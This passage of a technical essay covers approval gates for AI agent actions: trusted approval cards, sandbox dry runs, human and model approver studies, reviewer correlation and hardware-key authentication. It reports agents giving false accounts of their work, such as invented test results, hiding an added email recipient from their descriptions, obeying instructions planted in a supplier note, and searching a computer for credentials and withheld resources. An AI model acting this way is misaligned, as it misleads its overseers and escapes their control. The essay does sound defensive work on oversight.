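| Agent's explanation (unverified) | "This column is no longer used and can be removed." |

The blast radius field contradicts the agent's explanation, and the approver can see this without already knowing about the finance job. The 35-day period matters because a log covering only the previous four days would have shown no reads.

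If the finance job needs the column, it will fail on 1 November, 12 days after the last useful backup is gone. This is the most important fact in the request, but the approver has to combine two fields to work it out. The gate has both dates, so it can state this at the top of the request. The approver might then refuse and ask for a migration that first copies the codes into an archive table.

### Building the display from the change

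Trusted code, meaning code that the agent can't alter, should generate every field except the explanation directly from the change. If the agent writes the display, the approver is judging a description that may not match what the executor carries out.

The description can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. Among reports that recorded how an agent reacted to harm it had caused, Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11 per cent. If an agent doesn't detect that it has erased a file, it can't warn the approver beforehand.

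Text from outside can mislead the approver in the same way. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for agents that operate a web browser, gives the example of a page whose "Save draft" button submits a transfer of 5,000. A confirmation built from the label asks the user to approve saving a draft. The proposed card is built from the pending action, so it shows the transfer, the recipient and the amount, and it defaults to deny.

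Trusted code can still produce a misleading display if it copies the agent's values without care. *Approve What, Exactly?* sets six rules for its approval card:

1. The card shows each value with its type and in quotation marks, so two different changes never look the same. In a database, an empty value and the word "NULL" stored as text would otherwise be identical on screen.
2. Characters outside a permitted printable set appear as visible codes with a warning. A run of blank characters shrinks to a marker that gives their number, and a long value ends in a control that expands it, again with a warning.
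3. Names that the agent chose appear only in a separate section with a fixed prefix. An agent therefore can't create a field called "Verified" that looks like part of the gate's own display.
4. The title lists every target, including all recipients, accounts, web addresses and file paths, and the gate checks whether each recipient is new.
5. The card flags any command that hands program code directly to an interpreter such as Python.
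6. The agent's explanation stays folded away until the approver opens it, under a label that marks it as untrusted.

Tests of existing software in the same work show why the first rule matters. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's server show the user a form. In one test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts produced identical forms, and both payments ran after the form was accepted. The protocol's specification already directs sensitive interactions to a different mode, so the finding applies to developers who use the form for approvals anyway.

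Leaving fields out can also let attacks through. *Approve What, Exactly?* compared its full card with one that showed only the payee and the amount, as some banking confirmations do. The approver was simulated with assumed error rates, and the agent described its actions honestly. Attacks succeeded 20 per cent of the time with the short card and 6 per cent with the full one, because the short card did not show added recipients or altered messages.

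### Fifteen language models as approvers

The same work measured how much the source of the display matters by using 15 language models from nine vendors as automated approvers. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests under three conditions: the agent's description alone, the trusted card with the explanation in its marked box, and the trusted card without the explanation. Repeated runs brought the total to 6,120 decisions.

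In one of the attacks, a user asked the agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added a hidden copy to another address and left that out of its description. All 15 models approved the request when they read the description but refused it when they read the card, which listed both recipients in its title.

Across all the attacks, the models caught 30 per cent from the agent's description and 98 per cent from the trusted card. When an attack involved an extra recipient, a false account of the action or a hidden passage, the description contained nothing suspicious and no model caught it, but every model caught all of these from the card. The models did well with the description when it repeated the warning sign. For example, they caught 96 per cent of web addresses that used lookalike letters. With the card, they did worst on attacks that replaced a value with another plausible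 one, catching 88 per cent. An approver who sees an account number ending in 41 can't tell it is wrong unless she knows it should end in 14.

The models refused none of the harmless requests when they read the agent's description, but 16 per cent when they read the card, with individual models ranging from 0 to 39 per cent. Most of these refusals were due to the test material. To avoid using real content, the researchers had filled message bodies with strings such as "report placeholder", which appeared on the card but not in the description. The models gave the placeholder as a reason in 88 of the 103 refusals, and without those the false refusal rate would have been about 2 per cent. Placeholders don't explain the high catch rate for attacks, which would still be 92 per cent if every refusal that mentioned one counted as a miss. A real gate that masks customer data before showing a request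 could well cause similar false refusals.

The marked box did no measurable harm, as removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Unlike the simulated approver described earlier, current models evidently read the trusted fields when they have them. The experiment did not include people, who may behave like the models, the simulation or neither. Until someone tests this, collapsing the explanation is an easy precaution.

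### Reporting what a command did in a sandbox

A trusted card keeps a dishonest or mistaken description from misleading the approver, but the exact command it shows can still be uninformative. An approver who sees `python3 setup.py` also needs to know what running it will do.

Wu and colleagues built CAPER, a system that finds out what a command does by running it. CAPER takes a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment), disconnects the container from the network, runs the command there and records what happens. A language model acting as the approver then receives a report of the files changed, the protected files read, the output produced and the connections attempted. If the model allows the command, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why the model rejected the command.

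The researchers tested CAPER on 102 dangerous tasks in which a routine request called a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task was paired with a safe one that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that blocks both tasks in a pair, or neither, has not told them apart.

| What the model approver received, with the full dialogue | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
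|---|---|---|
| No report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Effects observed in the sandbox | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver saw the command's observed effects, they blocked the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks. When they saw a model's prediction of the effects instead, they prevented about as much harm but still blocked the command in most of the matching safe tasks. An approver may learn from a prediction that a script might delete something, but that is true of nearly any script. The predicted-effects field should therefore come from a run on a copy where possible, and the request should label any model's guess as such.

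When the report left out the lines showing the old and new text of changed files, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8 to 13.7 per cent. A good report also doesn't make up for a poor judge. With the report, a weaker model blocked 4.9 per cent of safe twins, down from 53.9 per cent without it, but harm didn't fall (33.3 per cent with the report, 25.5 per cent without).

One of the test cases resembles the shop's migration. A user asked the agent to run a database migration with the command `make migrate`, which also dropped three tables. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a model reviews commands by reading the conversation rather than checking the commands' effects, approved the command. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the approver blocked it. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which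 left the tables intact.

The file size was enough in that case, but a legitimate migration can also shrink a database. The names of the three tables and the number of rows in each would be far more useful to a human approver.

### Eighty volunteers and four interfaces

There is less evidence about human approvers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them 12 requests to approve or refuse, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful.

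Many of the harmful requests looked innocent on their own. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name are unremarkable, but the problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

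Twenty volunteers used each of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details. The third added the user's original restrictions and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in one place, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It did not label the effect a violation.

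| Interface | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Median time per decision | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact details added | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Restrictions and full log added | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

With the short description, people missed more than half of the harmful requests. Giving them more information accounted for most of the improvement. Reorganising the same information was associated with a further gain of about eight percentage points, but this estimate is uncertain because there were 20 people per interface. After adjustment, the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more, so the reorganisation may have made no difference. Volunteers decided about five seconds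 faster with the reorganised version than with the log.

False refusals rose with every step. The study can't show whether people read the fuller requests better or just became more suspicious, but comprehension also rose, which suggests that at least some of the gain came from better reading.

The fourth interface did no better than the log when a violation depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a single statement may compress a long chain too much, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. The sample is too small to be conclusive.

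A statement of consequences must also be correct, as every one in the study was. In a separate test without participants, the software that detects these consequences found 107 of 120 violations. When it had only part of the record of the agent's actions, its detection rate for violations spread over several steps fell from 86 to 64 per cent. An approver who trusts the summary will probably miss whatever the software missed. The design therefore links each statement to the events behind it and marks any gaps in the record.

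### How much detail an approver can use

The volunteers who saw the full log took more than twice as long per decision as those who saw the short description, and they reported a much higher workload. An approver with thirty requests a day may accept the extra work, but she won't read a raw record of everything a command did. In CAPER's tests on a second set of tasks, the raw record had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the report made from it.

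CAPER reaches that size by removing events that occur whenever any command runs, combining repeated events and keeping only events with consequences. It also counts what it leaves out, as a request for human readers should. An approver who sees "3 of 212 changed rows shown" can ask for the rest, but three rows without a count look like the whole change.

A sensible layout starts with whatever could change the decision. For the orders migration, this is the target, the permanent loss of 96,114 codes, the finance job and the date the undo stops working. The query log and the full output of the dry run can be one click away. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found this arrangement, a summary with expandable detail, in Cursor's administrator controls and in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. The exact change should stay on the first screen. If it is too long to fit,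 the summary has to cover all of it by giving the number of changes of each type.

The length should also depend on the risk. *The Verifiable Action Card* uses a single tap when the user's own instruction already named the recipient and the amount, and a fuller warning when it didn't. For the shop, a request to restart one web server during a sale might need only the server's name, the number of servers still running, the expected downtime and a ten-minute expiry. Approvers would learn to skim if a request like this had eight long fields.

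### What a dry run cannot predict

Some changes can't be run safely in advance because they affect other systems. A sandbox can restore a file, but it can't recall an email or reverse a bank payment. CAPER therefore blocks network access and reports attempted connections. The approver can see that a command tried to contact a payment service, for example, but not how the service would have responded.

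The results may differ from production wherever the copy does. *SENTINEL-RL* tests each proposed action on a simulated copy of the network and can predict, for example, that isolating a machine would cut off the only DNS server. It can do this only if the copy includes every machine that matters. A database copy usually has no customers using it, so a lock that lasts 3 seconds in the dry run could last much longer in production on a busy afternoon.

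A command can also behave differently on its second run, because its effects may depend on the time, on chance or on data that has changed. CAPER avoids one form of this problem by keeping the result of the run that the approver judged, so the command runs only once. Most production changes have to run again on the live system, so just before execution the gate should compare the current state with the state in the request, and cancel the request if they differ in a way that matters.

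If a prediction is missing, the request should identify what is missing. The software behind the Cumulative Consent Ledger returns "unknown" as a separate result when its record is incomplete. When every unknown was blocked and part of the record was unavailable, the agent completed only 76.7 per cent of its harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues propose sending such cases to a person and naming the missing evidence.

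The hardest effects to predict are those that appear later and somewhere else. A dry run of the orders migration would finish without an error because nothing inside the database needs the discount_code column, but the finance job, which runs on another machine, would fail on 1 November. The job's use of the column appears only in the query log, and only if the log goes back far enough to include the job's last run.

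## Showing the approver who disagrees

A reviewer who read the query log would object to the orders migration, because the log shows that finance_monthly still uses the column. The objection can prevent harm only if the approver sees it before she decides. Dissent surfacing means showing her any objections to the proposed change raised by reviewers or checks, along with the reasons.

### Where objections come from

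The quickest way to get an objection is to ask a second language model for reasons to refuse the change. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) had seven model reviewers examine each high-risk change, which took a median of about four seconds and cost about two US cents.

An objection based on a failed policy check or test is narrower and easier to verify. For example, the shop could have a rule that no migration may drop a column that another account has read in the past 35 days. The orders migration breaks that rule, and anyone can confirm this from the log. A human reviewer may know things that no log contains, such as the finance team's plan to reuse the column for next year's audit.

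An earlier refusal of the same change is also an objection. If the database owner refuses the migration on Monday and the agent resubmits it on Tuesday, the approver on duty may be someone else who doesn't know about the refusal. The gate should show her who refused, when and why. It should identify repeated requests by their target and predicted effects, because any edit changes the digest.

The approver also needs to know which reviewers gave no opinion, because a reviewer who couldn't open the query log, for example, has not agreed to the change. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for recording work that people and agents do together, makes abstention a separate event so that nobody confuses "I should not decide this" with a timeout or a failure.

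### What an average hides

Suppose five model reviewers score the orders migration from 0 (refuse) to 1 (approve). Four give it 0.9 and one gives it 0.2, for an average of 0.76. Five reviewers with mild doubts and no evidence could produce the same average. An approver who sees only the average will probably think the migration is fairly safe. But the reviewer who gave it 0.2 may have read the query log and found the finance job, while the other four searched the web application's code.

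Voting rules lose the same information. Under a majority vote, the migration passes by four to one. A quorum rule sets a minimum number of approvals, so the migration passes if the minimum is four and fails if it is five. With a veto, one designated reviewer can stop the change regardless of the others. In an example from *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026), a security reviewer vetoes an agent's request to open remote login on a company's servers to the whole internet. Shahid and colleagues add weighted votes, with or without a veto, and rules that require approval from any one reviewer or from all of them.

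*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) combines several of these rules. A change fails if a reviewer with a veto rejects it or if the number of rejections reaches a limit. It passes if neither happens and enough reviewers approve. Anything else goes to a higher level. With a minimum of four approvals and a limit of two rejections, the orders migration would pass unless the fifth reviewer held a veto. If one of the four approvers had abstained, leaving three approvals and one rejection, a person would have had to look at the request.

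Voting works best when reviewers make separate estimates of something nobody can look up. The query log shows whether finance_monthly reads the column, so it doesn't matter how many reviewers missed it. A gate can still use a vote to decide which requests to refuse or escalate automatically, but the approver should see the objection itself.

### The Challenger launch decision

Objections can also disappear when each level of an organisation passes only its conclusion to the next. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the booster joints, and the company recommended in writing not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged the evidence on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves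 and reversed the recommendation, although their engineers still objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The Rogers Commission, appointed by the president to investigate the accident, reported in 1986 that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the written recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. They had received, in effect, a single approval from the contractor. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

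An approval gate can fail in the same way if a coordinating agent collects the reviews and forwards only "reviewers recommend approval". The approver should therefore receive the reviewers' original objections directly. If a reviewer later reverses an objection, the reversal should appear beside it, not replace it. But one disaster can't show how often such objections are right. Engineers also raise concerns before launches that go well, and an approver who acted on every concern would approve very little.

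### Three reviewers and a rare fault

Acting on every objection means acting on more false alarms. Suppose three model reviewers each object to 60 per cent of harmful changes and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. All three miss a harmful change with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, so at least one objects to 93.6 per cent of harmful changes. All three accept a harmless change with probability 0.9³, or 72.9 per cent, so at least one objects to 27.1 per cent of harmless changes.

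If 1 change in 200 is harmful, 2,000 requests will include 10 harmful ones. The reviewers will object to about 9 of those and to about 539 of the 1,990 harmless ones, so only about 1.7 per cent of the requests they object to will be harmful. Requiring more reviewers to agree before the gate warns the approver makes the warnings more reliable, but more of the harmful changes get through without one.

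| The gate warns the approver if | Harmful changes with a warning | Harmless changes with a warning | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer objects | 93.6% | 27.1% | 1.7% |
| At least two object | 64.8% | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three object | 21.6% | 0.1% | 52.0% |

None of these rules is clearly best. An approver who finds that 98 warnings in 100 are wrong will soon stop reading them, but the stricter rules discard an objection raised only by the one reviewer who read the log. The better remedy is to improve the objections by requiring each to cite a log entry, a failed test or a line of code. If this cut each reviewer's rate of false objections from 10 to 1 per cent and left the 60 per cent chance of objecting to a bad change the same, about 14 per cent of the warnings under the first rule would be right.

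The calculation also assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent. If the reviewers always make the same errors, they will object to 60 per cent of harmful changes under all three rules, as one reviewer would. The approver will be worse informed than with one reviewer, because she will see three approvals for every harmful change they miss.

### How often language models make the same mistake

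Several studies have measured how similar the errors of different models are, mostly with exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second dataset, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the reviewers with more accurate models may therefore make their errors more similar.

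Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k reviewers have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and by the same formula three would be worth about 1.7. No number of similar judges could exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose errors stay positively correlated.

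Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. That is a good record, but an approver who saw nine approvals and no objections would probably expect fewer errors than one in eleven.

A correlation of 0.39 would make the three reviewers in the earlier calculation noticeably less effective as a group. In one simple model, they act as a single reviewer on 39 per cent of changes and independently on the rest. At least one would then object to about 80 per cent of harmful changes (0.39 × 60% + 0.61 × 93.6%), compared with 60 per cent if they always agreed and 93.6 per cent if they were independent.

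More recent models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. But on 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right, so the vote overruled a correct model on about 14 per cent of them. This is a strong argument for showing minority views, although someone still has to work out which minority view is right.

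*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all failed 6 of 46 graduate-level science questions, and that models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. The sample is small, and for one pair of models the overlap in wrong answers wasn't statistically significant.

The correlation could be higher or lower for infrastructure changes than for exam questions, because reviewers have different evidence to read. An organisation can measure it for its own reviewers by giving them past changes with known outcomes. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) argues that organisations should measure this correlation, because authenticated reviewers who follow every rule can still jointly approve a harmful change. In the paper's example, several reviewers read the same evidence and approve giving a service account write access to production,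 which breaks the isolation the system depends on. Models from different companies aren't necessarily independent. According to He and Yu, adding reviewers helps only if it measurably reduces how often many of them endorse the same bad change.

### Model reviewers tested on infrastructure changes

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* tested panels of model reviewers on invented changes to server clusters, databases and access permissions. He and Yu used 120 unsafe changes, such as deleting the only usable backup, and 250 safe ones, and ran each five times. Their full system assigns roles, such as database administrator or security auditor, to reviewers from different model families. It weights the reviewers' votes by past reliability and lets some roles veto a change.

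| Arrangement | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full system with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The single-model panel did no better than one agent checking its own work, though its small model may have held it back. Specific roles mattered a great deal. A reviewer told to check that backups survive will look for something a general reviewer may never consider. Vetoes reduced unsafe approvals from 3.7 to 0.3 per cent and raised false refusals by only half a percentage point.

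These results are probably optimistic, partly because He and Yu built the system, generated the changes from templates and decided which were unsafe. When they simulated reviewers with fully correlated errors, the full system's rate of unsafe approvals rose to 8.4 per cent. About a third of the test changes were unsafe, far more than in normal operation. If only 1 change in 200 were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, only about 14 per cent of the system's refusals would be justified.

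The experiment had no human reviewers. He and Yu assumed a typical waiting time for human approval but did not measure how well people decide, so the experiment can't show whether an approver would benefit from reading the panel's objections.

### How people respond to disagreement

Experiments on other kinds of decision suggest how approvers might react. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which used-car buyers received AI advice broken down by type of input. The advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not its parts agreed, yet participants found agreement reassuring. They got no feedback on their results, so they could not learn that agreement made no difference to accuracy. A row of green ticks from similar reviewers may reassure an approver in the same way.

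A dissenting opinion makes people less likely to conform but doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) showed people predictions from panels of AI advisers. They followed a panel of five most often when it was unanimous, and a single dissenting adviser partly relieved the pressure to conform. Disagreement made people rely less on the majority, sometimes even when the majority was right.

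Showing the approver both sides of the argument may help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 after either a debate between two AI systems or a consultation with one. People judged more accurately after the debate. Among those who initially held mainstream scientific views, accuracy fell from 65.5 to 52.6 per cent when a lone consultant argued against their initial belief. Similarly, an approver who reads one persuasive objection with no reply could refuse a sound change.

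Debate may not help an automated approver in the same way. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate as a judge after a debate or a consultation. After a consultation, it abandoned a correct answer in 11.5 per cent of cases and corrected a wrong one in only 3.7 per cent. A model approver therefore needs separate testing, with and without objections.

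### Genuine and assigned objections

An organisation can always get an objection by telling someone to object. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a genuine dissenter with three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The genuine dissenter stimulated the other group members' thinking more than any of the three. People can discount an argument if they know the speaker had to make it.

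Language models have made the assigned role of dissenter easy to fill, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) placed 48 people in groups of three seniors and one junior. Each group made one decision by ordinary chat and another with a model that posted a counterargument after every eight messages. Average satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.3 with ordinary chat to 5.9 with the model, on a seven-point scale. The tasks had no correct answer, so the study can't show that the decisions improved.

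Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates, a task with a correct answer. Each member had some information that the others lacked, and a group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Without help, 32.6 per cent of groups chose correctly, compared with 56.5 per cent of groups helped by a model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly.

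The model didn't know which candidate was best. It helped the groups make better use of what their members already knew, and when it addressed the whole group, members shared more of their private information about the best candidate (2.3 items on average, up from 1.7). The orders migration is similar because the finance team knows something that the database team doesn't. But Córdova and colleagues tested the three kinds of help together, so we can't tell how much the devil's advocate contributed, if anything. Their result supports asking the finance team what it knows at least as much as it supports generating objections.

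The model in that experiment also intervened only when it rated an intervention as likely to help. A reviewer in an approval gate needs the same freedom not to object. If it must always argue against the change, it will object to every harmless request, and the approver won't be able to use its objections to identify dangerous ones. "No objection found in the query log or the dry run" should be an acceptable answer.

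Even a reviewer that isn't required to object may invent faults. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to critique code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It found more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. A gate can remove some invented faults before a person sees them. For example, if a reviewer claims that finance_monthly read the column on 1 October, trusted code can look up the log entry and mark the claim as confirmed or not found.

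### Before or after the recommendation

If the approver reads "recommended: approve" before an objection, she may treat the objection as a minor reservation. The objection should appear before any recommendation, next to the field it disputes, which for the orders migration is the blast radius.

For the most dangerous changes, the gate can ask the approver to record a provisional decision before it shows her the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, with 199 people. They reduced overreliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which is a good reason to save them for a few requests a week.

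Reviewers should also commit to their opinions before they see anyone else's. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) simulated 100 agents that voted on what to admit to a shared knowledge base. Hiding votes until everyone had committed improved precision (the share of accepted items that were good) by more than 8 percentage points, more than any other part of the design. The agents followed programmed behaviours, so the size of the gain is specific to the simulation. But the rule adds almost no delay when the reviewers are models that can run in parallel.

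### Named or anonymous

The approver should know which model each automated reviewer uses and what it could read. Four approvals from copies of one model that searched the same code deserve about as much weight as one approval.

If the approver can see that the objection came from the owner of the finance job, she can call him and settle the matter in two minutes. But junior staff may keep quiet if their names are shown and a senior colleague wants the change. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.7 out of 7 during ordinary chat, while seniors rated theirs at 5.9. The model's counterarguments didn't change this significantly, even though the system also let people raise minority views anonymously.

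A reasonable compromise is to show the approver the objector's role and evidence, and keep the name in the audit record. In a team of three, everyone will guess who objected, so a small team gains little from anonymity and depends more on how its senior members react to objections.

### Advisory or blocking

An approver can proceed despite an advisory objection, but a blocking objection stops the change until someone with authority over the objection lifts it. Blocking suits objections that are rarely wrong and easy to confirm, such as a failed test of the backup that the undo plan depends on. It also suits objections from the human owner of an affected system, because the approver would otherwise weigh them against their own wish to get the work done.

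If a model objects to a change without identifying a specific problem, its objection should usually be advisory. Letting any one of the three reviewers described above block a change would stop 27 per cent of harmless requests. People would press for a way around the blocks, and whoever had the job of lifting them would soon do so by habit. The low rate of false refusals in He and Yu's test suggests that model vetoes can work if each reviewer has a specific role and only confident rejections count. An organisation should confirm this on its own changes before giving any model a veto.

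### Answers and reversal conditions

If the approver accepts a change despite an objection, the gate can require her to write down why. A reason that someone can check, such as "the finance team moved to the new discounts table on 2 October", is more useful than "Noted", which shows only that she typed something. Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't stop a person from approving something without reading it, and requiring a written reason can't either. If each answer took two minutes, answering all of the roughly 549 requests with objections in the earlier example would take about 18 hours, so the gate should require answers only for confirmed or blocking objections.

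The recommendation should include the condition that would reverse it. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) argues that every consequential choice in delegated work should carry such a condition, in a form that a third party can test. Lumbroso's format for recording decisions has five fields: the options, the recommendation, the rationale, the confidence and the falsifier, which is the finding that would overturn the recommendation. In one supporting case, a public software project withdrew a recommendation on the terms it had stated. Lumbroso presents the cases as illustrations, so it remains unclear whether the format improves decisions.

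A reversal condition is useful even if the agent that wrote it was careless, because the gate can test it. For the orders migration, the opinions and the condition might look like this:

| Source | Position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model reviewer 5 (backup and data use) | Objects | finance_monthly read the column on 1 October; confirmed in the query log |
| Policy check on recent reads | Failed | One other account read the column in the past 35 days |
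| Owner of the finance job | No answer yet | The gate sent the question at 10:45 |
| Model reviewers 1 to 4 (same model) | No objection | Searched the web application's code only |
| Earlier requests | No refusals | Compared by target and predicted effect over 90 days |
| Agent's recommendation | Approve | "Reverse if anything outside the web application reads this column" |

The query log already meets the condition the agent set for reversing the recommendation. The gate can therefore withdraw it and return the request to the agent without asking the approver to settle a disagreement between five models.

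## Authenticating the approver with a hardware-bound key

Suppose the agent returns with a better migration that copies the 96,114 discount codes into an archive table before dropping the column, and the finance team agrees to read them there. When the owner of the orders database approves it, the gate receives a message from her account and must verify that she sent it herself. Bashi AI could not verify this for its 71 merges because the technical lead and his agents shared an account.

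### When a second factor is independent

Services that need strong evidence of identity ask for two factors, such as a password the user knows and a phone the user has. The second factor helps because a thief who has the first usually lacks it. *Approve What, Exactly?* argues that the independence of the factors matters more than their number. If someone types a password and a one-time code into the same fake page, whoever runs the page gets both, so the two factors protect against that attacker no better than one.

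An approval gate should not let someone who controls the agent's machine produce an approval without the approver. That machine may be the approver's own laptop, if she lets a coding agent operate her browser or read her mail. The type of authentication factor doesn't guarantee this protection. A passkey (a signing key that replaces a password) counts as something she has, but it gives no independence if it is on the computer where the agent runs.

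An agent may try to obtain a credential even when no attacker is involved. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that early versions of its model Claude Mythos Preview sometimes searched the computer's process data for credentials and used resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

### How WebAuthn works

Web Authentication (WebAuthn) is the standard that lets a website check a passkey. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published the third version, *Web Authentication* (2026), in August. The standard has one procedure for registering a key and another for using it.

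At registration, the gate sends the approver's browser a random value and the gate's own domain name. She touches her hardware key, which generates a new key pair for that gate alone. The private key stays in the device, and the gate stores the public key under her name. The browser and the device together restrict the key pair to the gate's website, as W3C (2025) explained in an earlier draft, so a lookalike site can't request a signature made with the private key.

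When she later approves a change, the steps are these:

1. The gate generates a challenge, a nonce of at least 16 random bytes, and sends it to her browser. The challenge can also commit to the digest of the change.
2. The browser records the challenge and the origin, which is the web address of the page that asked for the signature. It passes a hash of this record to the key.
3. The key waits for her touch and, if the gate requires it, her PIN or fingerprint.
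4. The key signs the hash together with some data of its own: a hash of the gate's domain name, a counter, and flags that record whether she touched the key and whether she entered a PIN or gave a fingerprint.
5. The gate checks the signature with the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just issued, that the origin and the domain name are its own, and that the flags meet its requirements. If any check fails, it rejects the approval.

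The challenge check prevents replay, and the origin check rejects a signature collected on another website. The flags are inside the signed data, so software between the key and the gate can't change them without invalidating the signature. Libraries perform these checks, but the gate's developers have to set the expected origin and choose whether to require a PIN.

### Touch, PIN and fingerprint

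A touch shows that somebody was at the key, which WebAuthn calls user presence. User verification shows that this person also knew the PIN or had the right fingerprint or face. The device checks this itself and sends the gate only the result.

Anyone who walks past a laptop with a key left in it can touch the key and pass the user presence check, so a gate for production changes should require user verification. The gate must set this requirement explicitly, because WebAuthn's default is to prefer verification but not require it, and a gate that keeps the default may accept a touch alone.

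Many hardware keys have no keypad or fingerprint reader, so the approver types her PIN on the computer, where other software may be able to read it. Touching the key is then the only step that software can't perform for her.

### Device-bound keys, synced passkeys and attestation

A device-bound key never leaves the hardware that generated it. A synced passkey is copied to the user's other devices by a service such as Apple's iCloud Keychain or Google Password Manager. Syncing makes a lost phone much less of a problem, but the key is then only as safe as the least protected device or account that holds it. If the database owner registers a passkey on her phone and it syncs to the laptop where her coding agent runs, the approval no longer depends on a separate device. The gate can check WebAuthn flags that indicate whether a passkey can sync and whether it already has.

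A valid signature doesn't show where the private key is stored. Software can generate a key pair and produce signatures that pass every check in the procedure above. The simulated approvers in *Approve What, Exactly?* signed this way, with a program in place of the phone.

Attestation is the evidence of where the key is held. At registration, the device signs the new public key with a second key that its maker installed, and the gate checks that signature against the maker's published certificate. A valid signature shows that a genuine device of a particular model generated the key. Synced passkeys usually come without attestation, since the maker can't guarantee where the copies will go.

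Approval gates often skip checking attestation. In Microsoft's web framework for .NET, the default code for registering passkeys, *DefaultPasskeyHandler.cs*, accepts any attestation statement unless a developer replaces the function that verifies it. This is reasonable for a shopping site, where customers should be able to use whatever device they have. An approval gate that is supposed to require hardware keys has to check attestation itself and keep a list of accepted key models.

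### Six alternatives to a plain yes

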